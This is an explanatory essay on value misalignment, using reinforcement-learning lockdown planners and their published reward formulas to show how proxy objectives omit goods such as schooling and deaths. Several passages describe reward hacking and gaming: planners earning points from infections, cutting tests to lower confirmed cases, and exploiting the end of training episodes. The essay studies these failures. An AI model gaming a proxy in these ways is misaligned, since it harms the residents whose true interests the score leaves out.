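# Value misalignment between an AI system's objectives and human values: the case of pandemic modelling

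## What it means for a model's objective to misalign with human values

Value misalignment is a difference between the objective that an AI system pursues and the values of the people it acts for or affects. The objective (or objective function) is the quantity that designers build a system to maximize or minimize. They have to express it in variables and numbers, and most of what people care about does not come in that form. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Pandemic planning is a useful case for studying the problem because planners trade lives, income, schooling and liberty against one another, and several research groups have published the formulas their software uses to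 make these trade-offs.

### How an epidemic model works

Most epidemic models sort a population into groups and count how many people move between them each day. The SEIR model has four groups: the susceptible, who can still catch the disease; the exposed, who have caught it but cannot yet pass it on; the infected, who can pass it on; and the recovered. In the Institute for Disease Modeling's *SEIR and SEIRS models*, β is the rate at which infected people spread the disease to susceptible people, σ is the rate at which exposed people become infectious, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover. An average incubation of five days means σ = 1/5, and an average infection of ten days means γ = 1/10.

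A modeller can run the equations one day at a time, as in *Modeling and prediction of the 2019 coronavirus disease spreading in China*. Suppose an invented town has N = 100,000 people, of whom S = 98,000 are susceptible, E = 500 are exposed and I = 500 are infectious, with β = 0.4, σ = 0.2 and γ = 0.1. In one day, β × S × I / N = 0.4 × 98,000 × 500 / 100,000 = 196 people are newly exposed. A fifth of the 500 exposed people (100) become infectious, and a tenth of the 500 infectious people (50) recover.

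| Group | Today | Leave | Arrive | Tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 98,000 | 196 | 0 | 97,804 |
| Exposed | 500 | 100 | 196 | 596 |
| Infected | 500 | 50 | 100 | 550 |
| Recovered | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 1,050 |

The same formulas then use tomorrow's figures to calculate the next day's. The model represents public measures, such as closing schools, as changes to β. If a set of closures halved β to 0.2, the town would have 98 new exposures instead of 196, and the figures for every later day would change too.

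The model's equations don't specify that 98 exposures are better than 196, or how much lost schooling that reduction would justify. People add those judgements when they use the model to help make a decision, and how much judgement they add depends on how they use it.

### Forecasting, comparing and searching

*Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes forecasts, which are unconditional predictions, from scenario projections, which predict what would happen if certain conditions held. A good forecast gives a range of possible outcomes and their probabilities. A hospital manager who learns that there is an 80% chance of 40 to 60 admissions next week still has to work out what to do. Some modelling groups deliberately go no further than prediction. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, the British group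 SPI-M-O models only the epidemiology, not economics or behaviour, and neither makes nor suggests policy decisions.

Scenario projections can compare options, such as the same epidemic with a measure in force nowhere, in one region, or everywhere. Runge and colleagues reviewed 17 rounds of projections from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which pooled the work of many teams. Three rounds compared decisions with one another, six combined a decision with an uncertainty such as a new variant, and eight explored uncertainties alone. People still choose among the options, but the selection of outcomes to project already reflects values. The Hub's teams projected cases, hospitalisations and deaths, so an official who works from those projections gets no estimate of lost schooling.

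A third kind of model searches for the best option itself. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) describes one for England. The model extends SEIR to 14 groups to cover vaccination and intensive care. Every ten days over a simulated 300-day period, the software picked one of four levels of restriction, from minimal to very strong, to minimise the sum of the accumulated burden on intensive care and a penalty for each level of restriction. The paper tests two methods. One looks for the best thresholds of intensive-care occupancy at which to tighten or relax restrictions. The other is a form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to collect more reward. It runs many simulated futures and keeps an estimate of each action's long-run reward.

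In a simulation, both methods cut the intensive-care burden substantially compared with what the government actually did. Whether England would have been better off overall depends on whether the cost term reflects how much restrictions harm people. The team set that term through experiments on synthetic data and conversations with epidemiological experts.

### Objective, reward, proxy and decision rule

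Suppose the council of the invented town buys a planner of this searching kind. At the end of each simulated day the software receives a *reward*, which is just a score: minus one point for every patient in intensive care, and minus 20 points for each level of closure, on a scale from zero to three. The total of these rewards over time is the *objective*. After thousands of simulated epidemics the software arrives at a *decision rule*, a mapping from what it observes to what it does, such as "above 15 intensive-care patients, go to level two". (Machine-learning papers call this a "policy", which is an unlucky word in a discussion of governments.)

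Now suppose that level two can mean closing the schools or closing the bars and restaurants. In a 30-day simulation, closing the schools leaves an average of 10 people in intensive care, and closing the bars leaves 11. Closing the schools scores −300 for patients and −1,200 for closure, or −1,500 in all. Closing the bars scores −1,530, so the software recommends closing the schools.

Many residents would probably rather have one more intensive-care bed in use than send every child home for a month. The software doesn't compare the two, because its reward is based on patient counts and closure levels and has no term for schooling. What the residents want, all things considered, is the *true objective*, which nobody has written down in full. The patient counts and closure levels are a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in that the software optimises instead. The software has no fault in the ordinary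 sense, since it found the highest score available.

Real planners' objectives are not much richer than this. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning in epidemic control, finds that current methods mainly weigh harm to health against economic cost. Even the health part of the objective can reward something its designers did not intend. *Optimization of Infectious Disease Intervention Measures Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a planner for UK data whose health reward adds a point for each newly recovered person and subtracts weighted points for new infections, severe infections and deaths. Only people who caught the disease can recover from it, so if the weight on infections were below one, a mild case that ended in recovery would raise the total (leaving aside any discount for time). The planner would then earn points by letting mild cases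 happen.

### How researchers define the mismatch

In the fourth edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe the value alignment problem as achieving "agreement between our true preferences and the objective we put into the machine". They criticise what they call the standard model of AI, in which people supply a complete objective and the machine optimises it. This works for chess, which has a built-in objective, but it works badly for a self-driving car. A car that only maximised safety would never leave the garage, so somebody has to decide how much risk a journey is worth and how much the car may annoy other drivers. In a laboratory, a designer who gets this wrong can reset the system and try again, but a town cannot undo the effects of a lockdown.

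Much in that definition depends on what "our" refers to. The philosopher Iason Gabriel divides alignment into a technical task, how to encode values in a system, and a normative one, which values to encode. For the council, the normative task is to decide whether schooling matters and how much. The technical task is to find a variable that tracks schooling and get the software to respond to it properly. The two tasks are not fully independent, because software that maximises a sum works well for values that people are willing to add up, but poorly for something like a right to visit a dying parent, which many people are unwilling to trade for any number of points.

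Even for one person, "what we want" can mean several things. The mayor may ask for intensive care to stay below capacity, but surely doesn't intend this to be done by sending patients to the next county. Residents' behaviour may show a taste for crowded bars that isn't in their interests. An objective can match any one of instructions, intentions, behaviour and interests while missing the rest. Defining what we want is harder with more than one person, and Gabriel and Ghazavi point out that most technical discussion imagines one person with one machine. They use "social value misalignment" for systems that clash with what a society wants from them, such as biased tools in health care or lending. In a reply printed in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell wrote that nobody he knows in the field expects to install one universal set of human values.

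LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), who may not serve the principal's interests. Employers and employees are the usual example. LaCroix treats a human as the principal and an AI system as the agent. A value alignment problem can arise when the agent's objective function differs from the principal's true objective, or when one side has information that the other lacks. LaCroix uses this framework to identify three axes along which alignment can fail.

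The *objectives* axis concerns how well the formula captures the goal. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, where the stated aim is to reduce crime but the software learns from arrest records. Arrests measure police activity better than they measure crime. More patrols in a district produce more arrests, which then justify more patrols.

The *information* axis concerns what people can see and check. LaCroix takes three forms of the problem from economics: nobody can verify whether the outcome met the goal, the principal cannot observe how the agent works, or the principal never knew what kind of agent it was taking on. A council that receives the advice "level two from Monday" and cannot find out why has a problem on this axis, no matter how good the formula is.

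The *principals* axis concerns whose goals count. LaCroix separates "shareholders", a broad group that includes developers, users and regulators, from "stakeholders", the people whom a system affects. The town's planner might serve the hospital well but fail the parents. Progress on one axis can also create problems on another. Including more groups' concerns makes the formula harder to write and, because it is more elaborate, harder to check.

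LaCroix objects that both halves of Gabriel's division fall on the objectives axis. The division suggests that alignment will follow once people have found the right values and encoded them correctly, which leaves out secrecy, unequal access to data and conflicts over who has authority.

In the council's case, residents would have no way to contest even a perfect formula if the contractor refused to show it to them.

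These definitions put the fault in different places. Russell and Norvig locate it in the objective. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, locate it in behaviour, defining a system as misaligned if it tends to act against people's intentions, values or norms. LaCroix locates it in the relationship between people and the system. A planner with a flawless objective that nobody on the council can inspect has no value alignment problem under Russell and Norvig's definition, and none under Bengio and colleagues' as long as it behaves well, but it has one under LaCroix's. This wider definition covers a real problem, but it gives the same name to an opaque planner and one with a wrong objective, which need different repairs. It seems better to keep "value misalignment" for the mismatch itself, and to treat poor information as a reason why people fail to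 notice it. LaCroix is also right that a system is always misaligned *with somebody*, so a claim of misalignment is incomplete unless it specifies with whom.

LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure the size of the mismatch for complex goals, because anyone with a reliable measure could use it to write a better objective. This is persuasive for a complete measure, but people can still notice particular omissions, as when a parent sees that the formula has no term for schools.

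A wrongly specified objective is a formula that differs from what its designers wanted, like the town's reward, which leaves out schooling. Even when the formula is right, a system can learn the wrong goal if training leads it to pursue something else that happened to fit the training data.

### Factual error, bad luck and disagreement

A model with a good objective can still give bad recommendations if its inputs are out of date. In May 2020, Austin, Texas, adopted a staged alert system with hospital-admission triggers that researchers had optimised. In October, according to *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, the main hospital systems cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity for COVID-19 from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The researchers reran the analysis with the same objective, to protect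 the hospitals with as little closure as possible, and concluded that the triggers for the two strictest stages should be lowered.

Other factual assumptions can cause the same problem. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, also on Austin, lists several simplifying assumptions: no influenza season competing for beds, a constant degree of relaxation after each lockdown, and no separate treatment of nursing homes or homeless people. Any of these could lead to poor advice even if the model's objective is good.

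One way to distinguish a factual error from a misaligned objective is to imagine giving the system the true facts. If the bad recommendation goes away, the error was factual, but if the system only becomes more efficient at closing schools, the objective is at fault. Some numbers involve both facts and values. The cost that Iannucci and colleagues assign to a level of restriction depends on how much income people lose, which is a factual question, and on how many days of intensive care that income is worth, which is a value judgment.

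A bad outcome can result from chance rather than misalignment. If a forecaster gives a 10% probability that admissions will pass 100, and they do, the forecaster may not have made a mistake. About one in ten such forecasts should turn out that way, and only a long run of them can show whether the forecaster's probabilities are accurate. Similarly, a planner that takes a risk everyone concerned would have approved has not necessarily made a mistake if the result is bad.

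People may also simply disagree about what they want. A pensioner with lung disease and a parent of three may accept the same model and the same forecasts and still want different closures. They would disagree even if the town had no software. Their disagreement becomes misalignment once the council adopts a planner with one fixed set of weights, because the planner will then fit one of them better than the other, and more data will not settle what the weights should be.

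### When the objective distorts what people learn from a model

A forecasting model has no objective for choosing public measures, but one that learns from data does have an objective, usually a measure of error that training minimizes. This objective can also differ from what the model's users want. Boge, in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, calls this an epistemic alignment problem, in which the values at stake are knowledge, truth and understanding.

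Boge's main case comes from particle physics. Physicists trained neural networks called autoencoders to compress images of simulated particle jets and then rebuild them. They expected a network trained on ordinary jets to rebuild strange ones badly, so a poor reconstruction might point to unknown physics. Early results looked promising. In 2021 Finke and colleagues swapped the two sets of images, training the network on the "strange" jets and treating the ordinary ones as anomalies, and the network stopped detecting anomalies. The "strange" images were more complex, with more bright pixels. The error measure was the mean squared error, which falls fastest when a network gets the bright pixels right, so the error reflected how complex an image was rather than how strange.

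Boge regards this as worse than a mismatch that researchers accept knowingly. The protein-structure program AlphaFold2, for example, learned from an error measure that favours accurate shapes and includes nothing about how proteins fold. Biologists know this and can use its predictions accordingly. The contrast is fair, but it depends on the user knowing about the mismatch, and in public health the official who acts on a forecast is often not the person who trained the model. Boge adds that skewed training data or the design of the network, as well as the error measure, can make a system diverge from what people want.

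Squared error could do similar harm in an epidemic forecast. Suppose a model that predicts cases across a region is off by 5% in a city with 10,000 cases and predicts none in a village that has 20. The city's error is 500 cases, or 250,000 when squared, while the village's is 20, or 400 when squared. Missing the village's entire outbreak therefore adds less than a six-hundredth as much to the total error as being off by 5% in the city, and a health officer who looked only at the total would think the model was doing well.

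## The value judgements inside a lockdown planner's reward function

Real planners' rewards look much like the one invented for the council's planner. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) describes PandemicSimulator, a simulated town in which a planner learns when to tighten and relax restrictions. The paper gives the whole reward formula with its weights, so a reader can calculate how many hospital patients the formula equates to a day of lockdown.

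### The simulated town

The SEIR model moves whole groups of people from one state to another. PandemicSimulator is an agent-based model, so it follows each person separately. Its standard town has 1,000 people, 300 homes, five offices, one school, a few shops and hair salons, and a hospital with ten places. Children spend eight hours a day at school on weekdays. Adults go to work, buy groceries once a week and visit a hair salon once a month. Everyone has a 1% chance of ignoring the rules in any given hour.

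The software picks contacts at random from the people in each place, and each contact with an infectious person carries about a 3% risk of infection. Someone who has four such contacts in a day therefore has an 11.5% chance of catching the virus (1 − 0.97⁴).

The planner acts as the government. Once a day it can raise restrictions by one stage, lower them by one, or leave them unchanged. It doesn't know who is infected, so it has to decide from hospital numbers and imperfect test results. Each day the town tests 2% of people at random and 30% of those with symptoms, and the tests miss 1% of infections among the people tested. Training runs in episodes of 120 simulated days, and the town resets after each episode.

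| Stage | Restrictions | Cost per day | Equivalent in patients above capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Sick people stay home, better hygiene, gatherings of up to 50 | 0.0125 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Also masks, 30% fewer contacts, gatherings of up to 25, school and hair salons closed | 0.035 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Also 50% fewer contacts, no gatherings | 0.065 | 1.6 |
| 4 | Also 70% fewer contacts, offices and retail stores closed | 0.1 | 2.5 |

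The last two columns follow from the reward formula.

### The reward, term by term

At the end of each day the planner receives this score:

reward = −0.4 × max((n − C)/C, 0) − 0.1 × (stage/4)^1.5 − 0.02 × |stage today − stage yesterday|

Here n is the number of people in critical condition and C is the hospital's capacity, which is 10. Every term is zero or negative, so the highest possible daily reward is zero and the terms are easier to discuss as penalties.

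The hospital term is zero as long as the hospital has room, because of the "max". With 12 critical patients it is 0.4 × (12 − 10)/10 = 0.08, and each further patient adds 0.04. The restriction term rises from zero at stage 0 to 0.1 at stage 4, and the exponent of 1.5 makes each step up add more than the one before. The final term is a penalty of 0.02 for each change of stage, to discourage the planner from switching back and forth. Going from stage 0 to stage 4 and back takes eight changes, for a total penalty of 0.16.

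A day at the strictest stage lowers the reward by 0.1. A day with 12.5 critical patients, 2.5 above the hospital's capacity of 10, lowers it by the same amount (0.4 × 2.5/10 = 0.1). If we ignore later days and the penalty for switching stages, the planner will lock the town down for a day to keep three critically ill people from going without a hospital place, but not two. A day at stage 2 lowers the reward by less than a single patient above capacity does. The school has room for 300 pupils, so under the formula it is worthwhile to send up to 300 children home for a day if that keeps one critically ill person from going without a place.

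Neither trade is absurd, and many people would accept both, but the formula makes them whether or not anyone in the town has thought about them.

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the quantity it multiplies, so the weights of 0.4 and 0.1 do not mean that the hospital matters four times as much as the economy. The restriction term can never exceed 0.1, while the hospital term has no upper limit (50 critical patients would reduce the reward by 1.6). Only the ratios between the weights affect the best decision rule, so multiplying all three by ten would leave it unchanged.

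Dividing by hospital capacity is another value judgement. Doubling the hospital to 20 places would halve the penalty for each patient above capacity, from 0.04 to 0.02. The planner would then accept five people without a place instead of 2.5, although going without a place is just as dangerous in a town with a bigger hospital. The division sensibly lets the same formula work in towns of different sizes. In a town of 10,000 people with 100 places, each patient counts a tenth as much, and each lockdown falls on ten times as many people. But the formula also treats a town with a generous hospital as if it were a larger town.

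The figure of ten places also matters, because the reward function penalises illness only above that number. Kompella and colleagues say the capacity represents intensive-care beds, but they took the number from French Red Cross guidance on hospital beds in general, which suggests 8 to 11 per 1,000 people. *Optimal non-pharmaceutical intervention policy for Covid-19 epidemic via neuroevolution algorithm* (Saeidpour and Rohani, 2022) models the UK epidemic with 4,074 intensive-care beds for 66.4 million people, or about 0.06 per 1,000. At that rate, the simulated town would have no intensive-care beds.

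### What the planner gets for free

The reward function does not penalise illness while the hospital is below capacity. A day with ten people in critical condition and hundreds more ill at home scores the same as a day on which everyone is healthy. Limiting infections matters to the score only because they may fill the hospital later. *Towards Dynamic lockdown strategies controlling pandemic spread under healthcare resource budget* makes the same choice, with a planner that maximises people's mobility as long as hospitalisations stay within the region's capacity.

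The reward function has no term for deaths either, although the simulator models them. In its parameters, about 23% of hospital patients aged 65 and over die, but their deaths do not change the score while the hospital has room. When the hospital is over capacity, the formula usually penalises a death less than a recovery, because both remove a patient from the count of critical patients and death usually does so sooner. The simulator's typical stay is about 8 days before a death and about 11 before a recovery. At a penalty of 0.04 a day, the patient who dies lowers the score by 0.32 and the one who recovers lowers it by 0.44.

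The planner can only change the stage, and a rule that keeps the hospital below capacity will generally save lives, because people who cannot get a place are more likely to die. Hospital overflow is therefore a fairly good proxy for preventable deaths in this town. But a planner that relies on this proxy gets no reward for preventing a death that happens in a hospital with empty beds.

The restriction term is cruder because it depends only on the stage number, so it penalises the hundredth day of closure as much as the first. Moving from stage 1 to stage 2, which closes the only school, adds 0.023 to the penalty. Moving from stage 3 to stage 4, which closes all the offices and retail stores, adds 0.035, about one and a half times as much. The planner also cannot open the school and keep the hair salons shut, because stage 2 closes both.

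Kompella and colleagues call their mapping of stages to costs "arbitrary" and say that policymakers who used the simulator for real decisions would put in the real economic costs. They also say that no real community had used the resulting decision rules. In an ethics statement, they add that anyone who draws conclusions from the simulator must know its assumptions. It would therefore be unfair to criticise the formula as though they had proposed it as real policy.

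Still, using real economic costs would fix only part of the problem. A term for lost income would leave out what children lose when their school closes, except where it affects someone's earnings. The team could also use data to set the simulator's infection rate, which they adjusted until simulated deaths peaked after about 30 days, as deaths had in Sweden. No such data exist for the 0.1 in the restriction term, because it represents how much the town minds being locked down.

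### Other published rewards

The planner for UK data described earlier earned points for recoveries, probably without anyone intending the consequences. Saeidpour and Rohani included a similar bonus on purpose, to find out how Britain could best have followed its early strategy of mitigation. Under that strategy, the virus spreads slowly enough for hospitals to cope until enough people are immune for the epidemic to die out (herd immunity). Their main reward adds the share of the population that has recovered and subtracts penalties for intensive-care patients above capacity and for the strength of the restrictions. To compare two search methods, they used a simpler version that rewards the share of people who are newly infected and still incubating the virus.

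This reward led the planner to keep intensive care close to full for much of the epidemic and, at one point, to loosen restrictions because transmission was falling too fast to sustain itself. In Saeidpour and Rohani's model, an infected person initially infects 2.3 others, so herd immunity requires 1 − 1/2.3, or about 57% of people, to have been infected, which is about 38 million people in the UK. The reward has no term for deaths. Saeidpour and Rohani acknowledge that countries that suppressed the virus early did better on both health and the economy, but they argue for studying mitigation because suppression has to come early and may fail where the public resists it. That may be right, but it is a judgement about politics, and the formula includes it as a bonus for infection.

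They also tested different weights. Changing the penalty for overfull intensive care made little difference within the range they tried, because every value was high enough to prevent overflow. But the penalty for restrictions mattered a great deal. When its weight was above 0.0001, the best rule switched to one of two extremes, either suppressing the virus as fast as possible or doing nothing.

Beregi and Parag's *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* (2025) gives its planner a target number of new infections per day, which is 5,000 in the main COVID-19 simulations. The reward function subtracts 0.00026 for each infection away from the target, 0.01 for each day of limited social distancing, and 0.15, or 15 times as much, for each day of full lockdown. It subtracts a further 5 when infections are more than 50% over the target. Beregi and Parag note that some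 studies of COVID-19 put the ratio between lockdown and distancing at 5 or 6, and explain that they chose a larger one to separate the two levels more and get clearer qualitative results. That is reasonable in their study, which examines how reporting delays affect control. But at a ratio of 15, the penalty for a day of lockdown equals the penalty for being 577 infections away from the target, while at 5 or 6 it would equal the penalty for only about 190 to 230. Somebody who used the formula to manage a real epidemic would therefore get a planner that was much less likely to choose lockdown, because of a ratio chosen to make simulation results clearer.

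The reward function also penalises the planner when infections fall below the target. A day with no infections is 5,000 below it and carries a penalty of 1.3, almost as much as nine days of lockdown. The paper points out that a government that wanted to eliminate the virus could set the target to zero, but any higher target keeps this penalty. Beregi and Parag even set the penalty per infection by automatic tuning, to make the controller perform well, rather than from a view about how bad infections are.

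Khatami and Gopalappa (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning framework for controlling infectious disease outbreaks*, come closer to testing the effect of leaving a term out of the reward function. They trained one planner to protect the economy and keep hospitals within capacity, and another to prevent deaths as well. The planner without a deaths term used 62 days of 50% lockdown and 46 days of 25% lockdown, and lifted all restrictions by day 209. About 79% of people caught the virus. The planner with the term began restrictions much earlier and kept them going for the rest of the 400-day simulation.

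The comparison is imperfect because they also set the death rate to zero in the runs without the deaths term, which they meant for diseases that rarely kill. But the death rate does not affect how the virus spreads in their equations, so the difference in lockdowns must come almost entirely from the reward. They call the reward function "a subjective metric" that has to fit the case at hand. Their penalty for overfull hospitals is also a fixed daily amount, so it does not grow with the number of patients left without a bed.

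*Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* (Bolshov and Chumachenko, 2026) reviews 13 studies, 11 of which trade the severity of the epidemic against social and economic costs. For five of those 11, the review's table gives the cost simply as the strictness of the measures, as in PandemicSimulator. Only one study includes a psychological cost of restrictions. The two studies that do not make this trade-off reward lower infection and limit the measures with a fixed budget.

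*Empowering Epidemic Response* lists the terms of six planners that balance lives against livelihoods. On the health side, they count infections, confirmed cases, hospital patients, deaths, or years of healthy life lost. On the other side, they count days of lockdown, lost movement, retail sales, vaccinations, or money. None has a term for schooling. In the planner by Ohi and colleagues, each person who can move around adds between 0.8 and 1 to the economy, and people who are infectious or dead add nothing. The planner by Khadilkar and colleagues subtracts 1 for each day that a region spends in lockdown, 1 for each infection and 2.5 for each death. A public meeting would be unlikely to agree that a death is only two and a half times as bad as an infection. The review criticises plain weighted sums because they can hide good compromises, especially when the researchers chose the weights badly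 or measured the harms inaccurately.

Dividing the cost of the strictest restrictions by the cost of each harm shows how far apart the formulas are.

| Planner | One day of the strictest restrictions costs as much as |
|---|---|
| Kompella and colleagues | 2.5 critical patients above capacity for a day, in a town of 1,000 |
| Khadilkar and colleagues | One infection, or 0.4 of a death, in one of 100 regions |
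| Beregi and Parag | Being 577 infections away from the daily target |
| Khatami and Gopalappa | Six deaths |
| Saeidpour and Rohani | Less than a hundred-thousandth of an intensive-care patient above capacity, in the UK |

The rows describe different places and different restrictions, so they are not competing estimates of the same quantity. The entry for Saeidpour and Rohani is so small because they put such a large weight on exceeding intensive care capacity that the penalty is effectively a ban. Taken literally, their formula would shut down all transmission in Britain for about 400 years to avoid one day with one patient over capacity. They surely do not endorse this trade-off, and the weight does no harm while the planner can always stay within capacity. If the epidemic were already too far along for that, the trade-off would start to matter.

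### Wrong weights, wrong measure, too narrow a scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, describe three kinds of mistake that can make a reward depart from what people want, and illustrate them with traffic. *Misweighting* means the reward includes the right concerns but gives them the wrong relative importance, such as too little weight on carbon emissions compared with travel time. An *ontological* mistake means using the wrong measure for a concern, such as average speed in place of average commuting time. A mistake of *scope* means measuring over too small an area or too short a period. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may push traffic jams onto local streets.

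PandemicSimulator's formula can illustrate all three. Suppose the town's residents have debated the published formula and agreed that it is exactly what they want. Any change to it would then be a mistake by their standards.

**Wrong weights.** If a programmer enters the hospital weight as 0.2 instead of 0.4, the daily penalty for each patient above capacity falls to 0.02, and a day at the strictest stage counts as much as a day with 15 critical patients instead of 12.5. Suppose the town is at stage 3 and a week at stage 4 would prevent eight patient-days above capacity. The extra restrictions add a penalty of 7 × 0.035 = 0.245, and going up a stage and back down adds 0.04, or about 0.285 in total. Under the residents' formula, the week avoids a penalty of 8 × 0.04 = 0.32, so the planner should move to stage 4. With the halved weight, it avoids only 0.16, so the planner stays at stage 3 and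 leaves the offices open.

A wrong weight changes the recommendation only when the decision is close. If the week at stage 4 would prevent 40 patient-days, both versions recommend it. This may partly explain why Pan and colleagues found no misalignment when they underweighted health costs on this simulator, although leaving out political cost did cause misalignment.

They class the missing political cost as an ontological mistake. One could equally call it a weight of zero, since a formula that omits political cost gives the same results as one that multiplies it by zero. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a council can fix a bad weight by changing a number, but before it can add a missing term it has to work out how to measure what was left out.

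**Wrong measure.** Suppose the residents also want to count infections, including mild ones, and the programmer adds a cost of 0.005 for each newly confirmed case. Confirmed cases are easy to count, and they rise and fall roughly with infections when the amount of testing stays fixed. In the simulator, 57% of infected people have symptoms. If 100 people are infected, one day's tests should find about 0.3 × 57 + 0.02 × 43 ≈ 18 of them, for a cost of 0.09.

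The published planner cannot choose how much to test. If it could, halving the tests would halve the confirmed cases to nine and reduce the daily penalty by 0.045, which is more than the penalty for stage 2. But the epidemic would get worse, because the simulator asks people to stay home only after they test positive, so fewer tests mean more infectious people at work and at school.

A planner rewarded for keeping confirmed cases low would score better with fewer tests, even if it had data on every infection. Better information would correct only factual errors, such as the one in an epidemic simulated by Beregi and Parag. Only 30% of infections in the simulation were reported, and the planner held reported cases near the target while true infections ran higher.

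This mistake is easy to make, because confirmed cases are a natural thing to count. One of the planners in *Empowering Epidemic Response*, which An and colleagues designed to open and close travel between cities, is penalised for confirmed cases. Eva, which Greece used at its borders to decide which travellers to test, was instead rewarded for finding as many infected travellers without symptoms as possible. Both choices make sense as long as the planner has no control over testing.

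The reward function's scope is too narrow because each training episode ends on day 120 and nothing after that counts. In the simulator, a person who becomes seriously ill reaches the hospital an average of about 11 days after infection: 2.9 days before becoming infectious, 2.3 more before symptoms start, and 5.9 from symptoms to hospital. Most of the hospital patients infected after about day 109 therefore arrive too late to affect the score. Lifting all restrictions in the last week and a half would count as pure gain, even if it started a wave that filled the hospital on day 130. The planner would have trouble timing this precisely because its inputs do not include the date, but no training episode included the harm from such a wave.

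Costs before day 120 also count for less the later they occur. The training method uses a standard technique called discounting, which multiplies each day's reward by 0.99 for every day of delay, so a patient above capacity 69 days from now counts half as much as one today. Engineers often choose this number because it helps the software learn, but it has the same effect as deciding to care less about people who fall ill later.

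Extending the episode would still not capture harms that take years to appear, such as the effects of missed schooling. Other planners have similar limits. *Using mobility data in the design of optimal lockdown strategies* penalises only deaths predicted within the period it optimises, so it leaves out anyone who catches the virus near the end of that period and dies a few weeks later.

A reward function can also cover too small an area. Khatami and Gopalappa modelled two neighbouring jurisdictions with travel between them, but the reward covered only one. If its residents carried the virus across the border, the planner's reward did not fall unless the infections spread back.

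## Why optimising an incomplete objective causes damage

The town's formula has no term for schooling, but an official could still use it to choose well between two plans that treat the schools alike. An omission like this becomes harmful when software searches through many plans for the highest score, because the software can often raise the score by giving up something the formula leaves out.

### Goods that compete for the same resources

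*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this as a theorem. In its model, people value several goods, and more of any good is better. Resources are limited, so eventually more of one good means less of another. Each good also cannot fall below a minimum level. An AI system receives an objective that includes only some of the goods, and it changes the world step by step to raise its score on that objective.

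If the system settles on a final state, every good missing from the objective will be at its minimum. Suppose, for example, that schooling is missing from the objective and is still above its minimum. Cutting schooling slightly would free resources for a little more health, which would raise the score, so the system would not yet have settled.

Suppose a council has 100 units of effort to divide among health (h), the economy (e) and public trust (t). The true value to residents is √h + √e + √t, so each extra unit spent on a good adds less value than the one before. The council's software maximises √h + √e, a proxy that omits trust.

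| Health | Economy | Trust | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 12.2 | 16.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 12.6 | 17.1 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 13.4 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Moving 20 units from the economy to health raises both the proxy and the true value. After that, the software can only raise the proxy by taking effort from trust. By the time trust is down to 10, residents are slightly worse off than they were at the start, although the proxy has risen at every step. Taking away the last unit of trust does the most net harm, because it lowers the true value by 1 point and the extra health and economic activity add only 0.07. The best split would have been 33 units each, with a true value of 17.3.

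The early improvement depends on the route. Software that always took the steepest path up the proxy would take from trust from the first step, and true value would fall from that step too. Both routes end at 50/50/0.

The damage in this example is limited, because trust cannot fall below zero and losing all 20 units of it lowers true value by only about 4.5 points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the damage has no limit. The minimum level of at least one omitted good must be low enough, and extra units of the included goods must either add less and less value or require giving up more and more of everything else. If true value in the example were a sum of logarithms instead of square roots, it would fall without limit as trust approached zero. Under these conditions it doesn't matter which goods the objective includes, as long as it leaves one out. The paper illustrates this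 with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of the four the objective included, users and designers eventually became worse off than at the start.

A system might give some weight to goods that its objective leaves out. Wang and Huang (2026) model this case in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* by letting unmeasured goods keep a fraction of their proper weight. Their analysis builds on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. If trust kept half its weight in the council's example, the system would give it 11 units instead of 33, and true value would be 16.7, about the same as at the start.

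Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking (scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the true objective) is a structural feature of optimised systems, not a bug that engineers can fix. Their proof shows that some loss is unavoidable in the model, but the loss can be tiny. If trust kept nine tenths of its weight, true value would be 17.30, compared with a best possible 17.32. They also argue that evaluation falls further behind as a system gains more tools, because tools interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs, some of which will need their own checks.

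### How well an epidemic fits the theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not discuss epidemics, so whether their result applies depends on whether their assumptions hold.

Schooling fits the theorem well because closing schools reduces contacts, so a planner can give up schooling to get fewer infections. Nurses' hours, public money and people's patience are also limited. But some goods can improve together for a while. Saeidpour and Rohani acknowledged that countries that suppressed the virus early did better on both health and the economy, so a country that has not yet done this may be able to improve both. The theorem matters once these joint gains have run out.

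The theorem's assumption is more doubtful for trust. People who distrust their government may ignore its rules, in which case a planner that used up all the public's trust would also worsen public health. The planner would then have a reason to preserve as much trust as compliance requires, but no more, provided its simulator links trust to compliance. In PandemicSimulator, people are no more likely to ignore the rules after a long lockdown than after a short one, so a planner trained there could exhaust the town's trust without lowering its score. The assumption can therefore hold in the simulator the planner learns from even if it is false in the real world.

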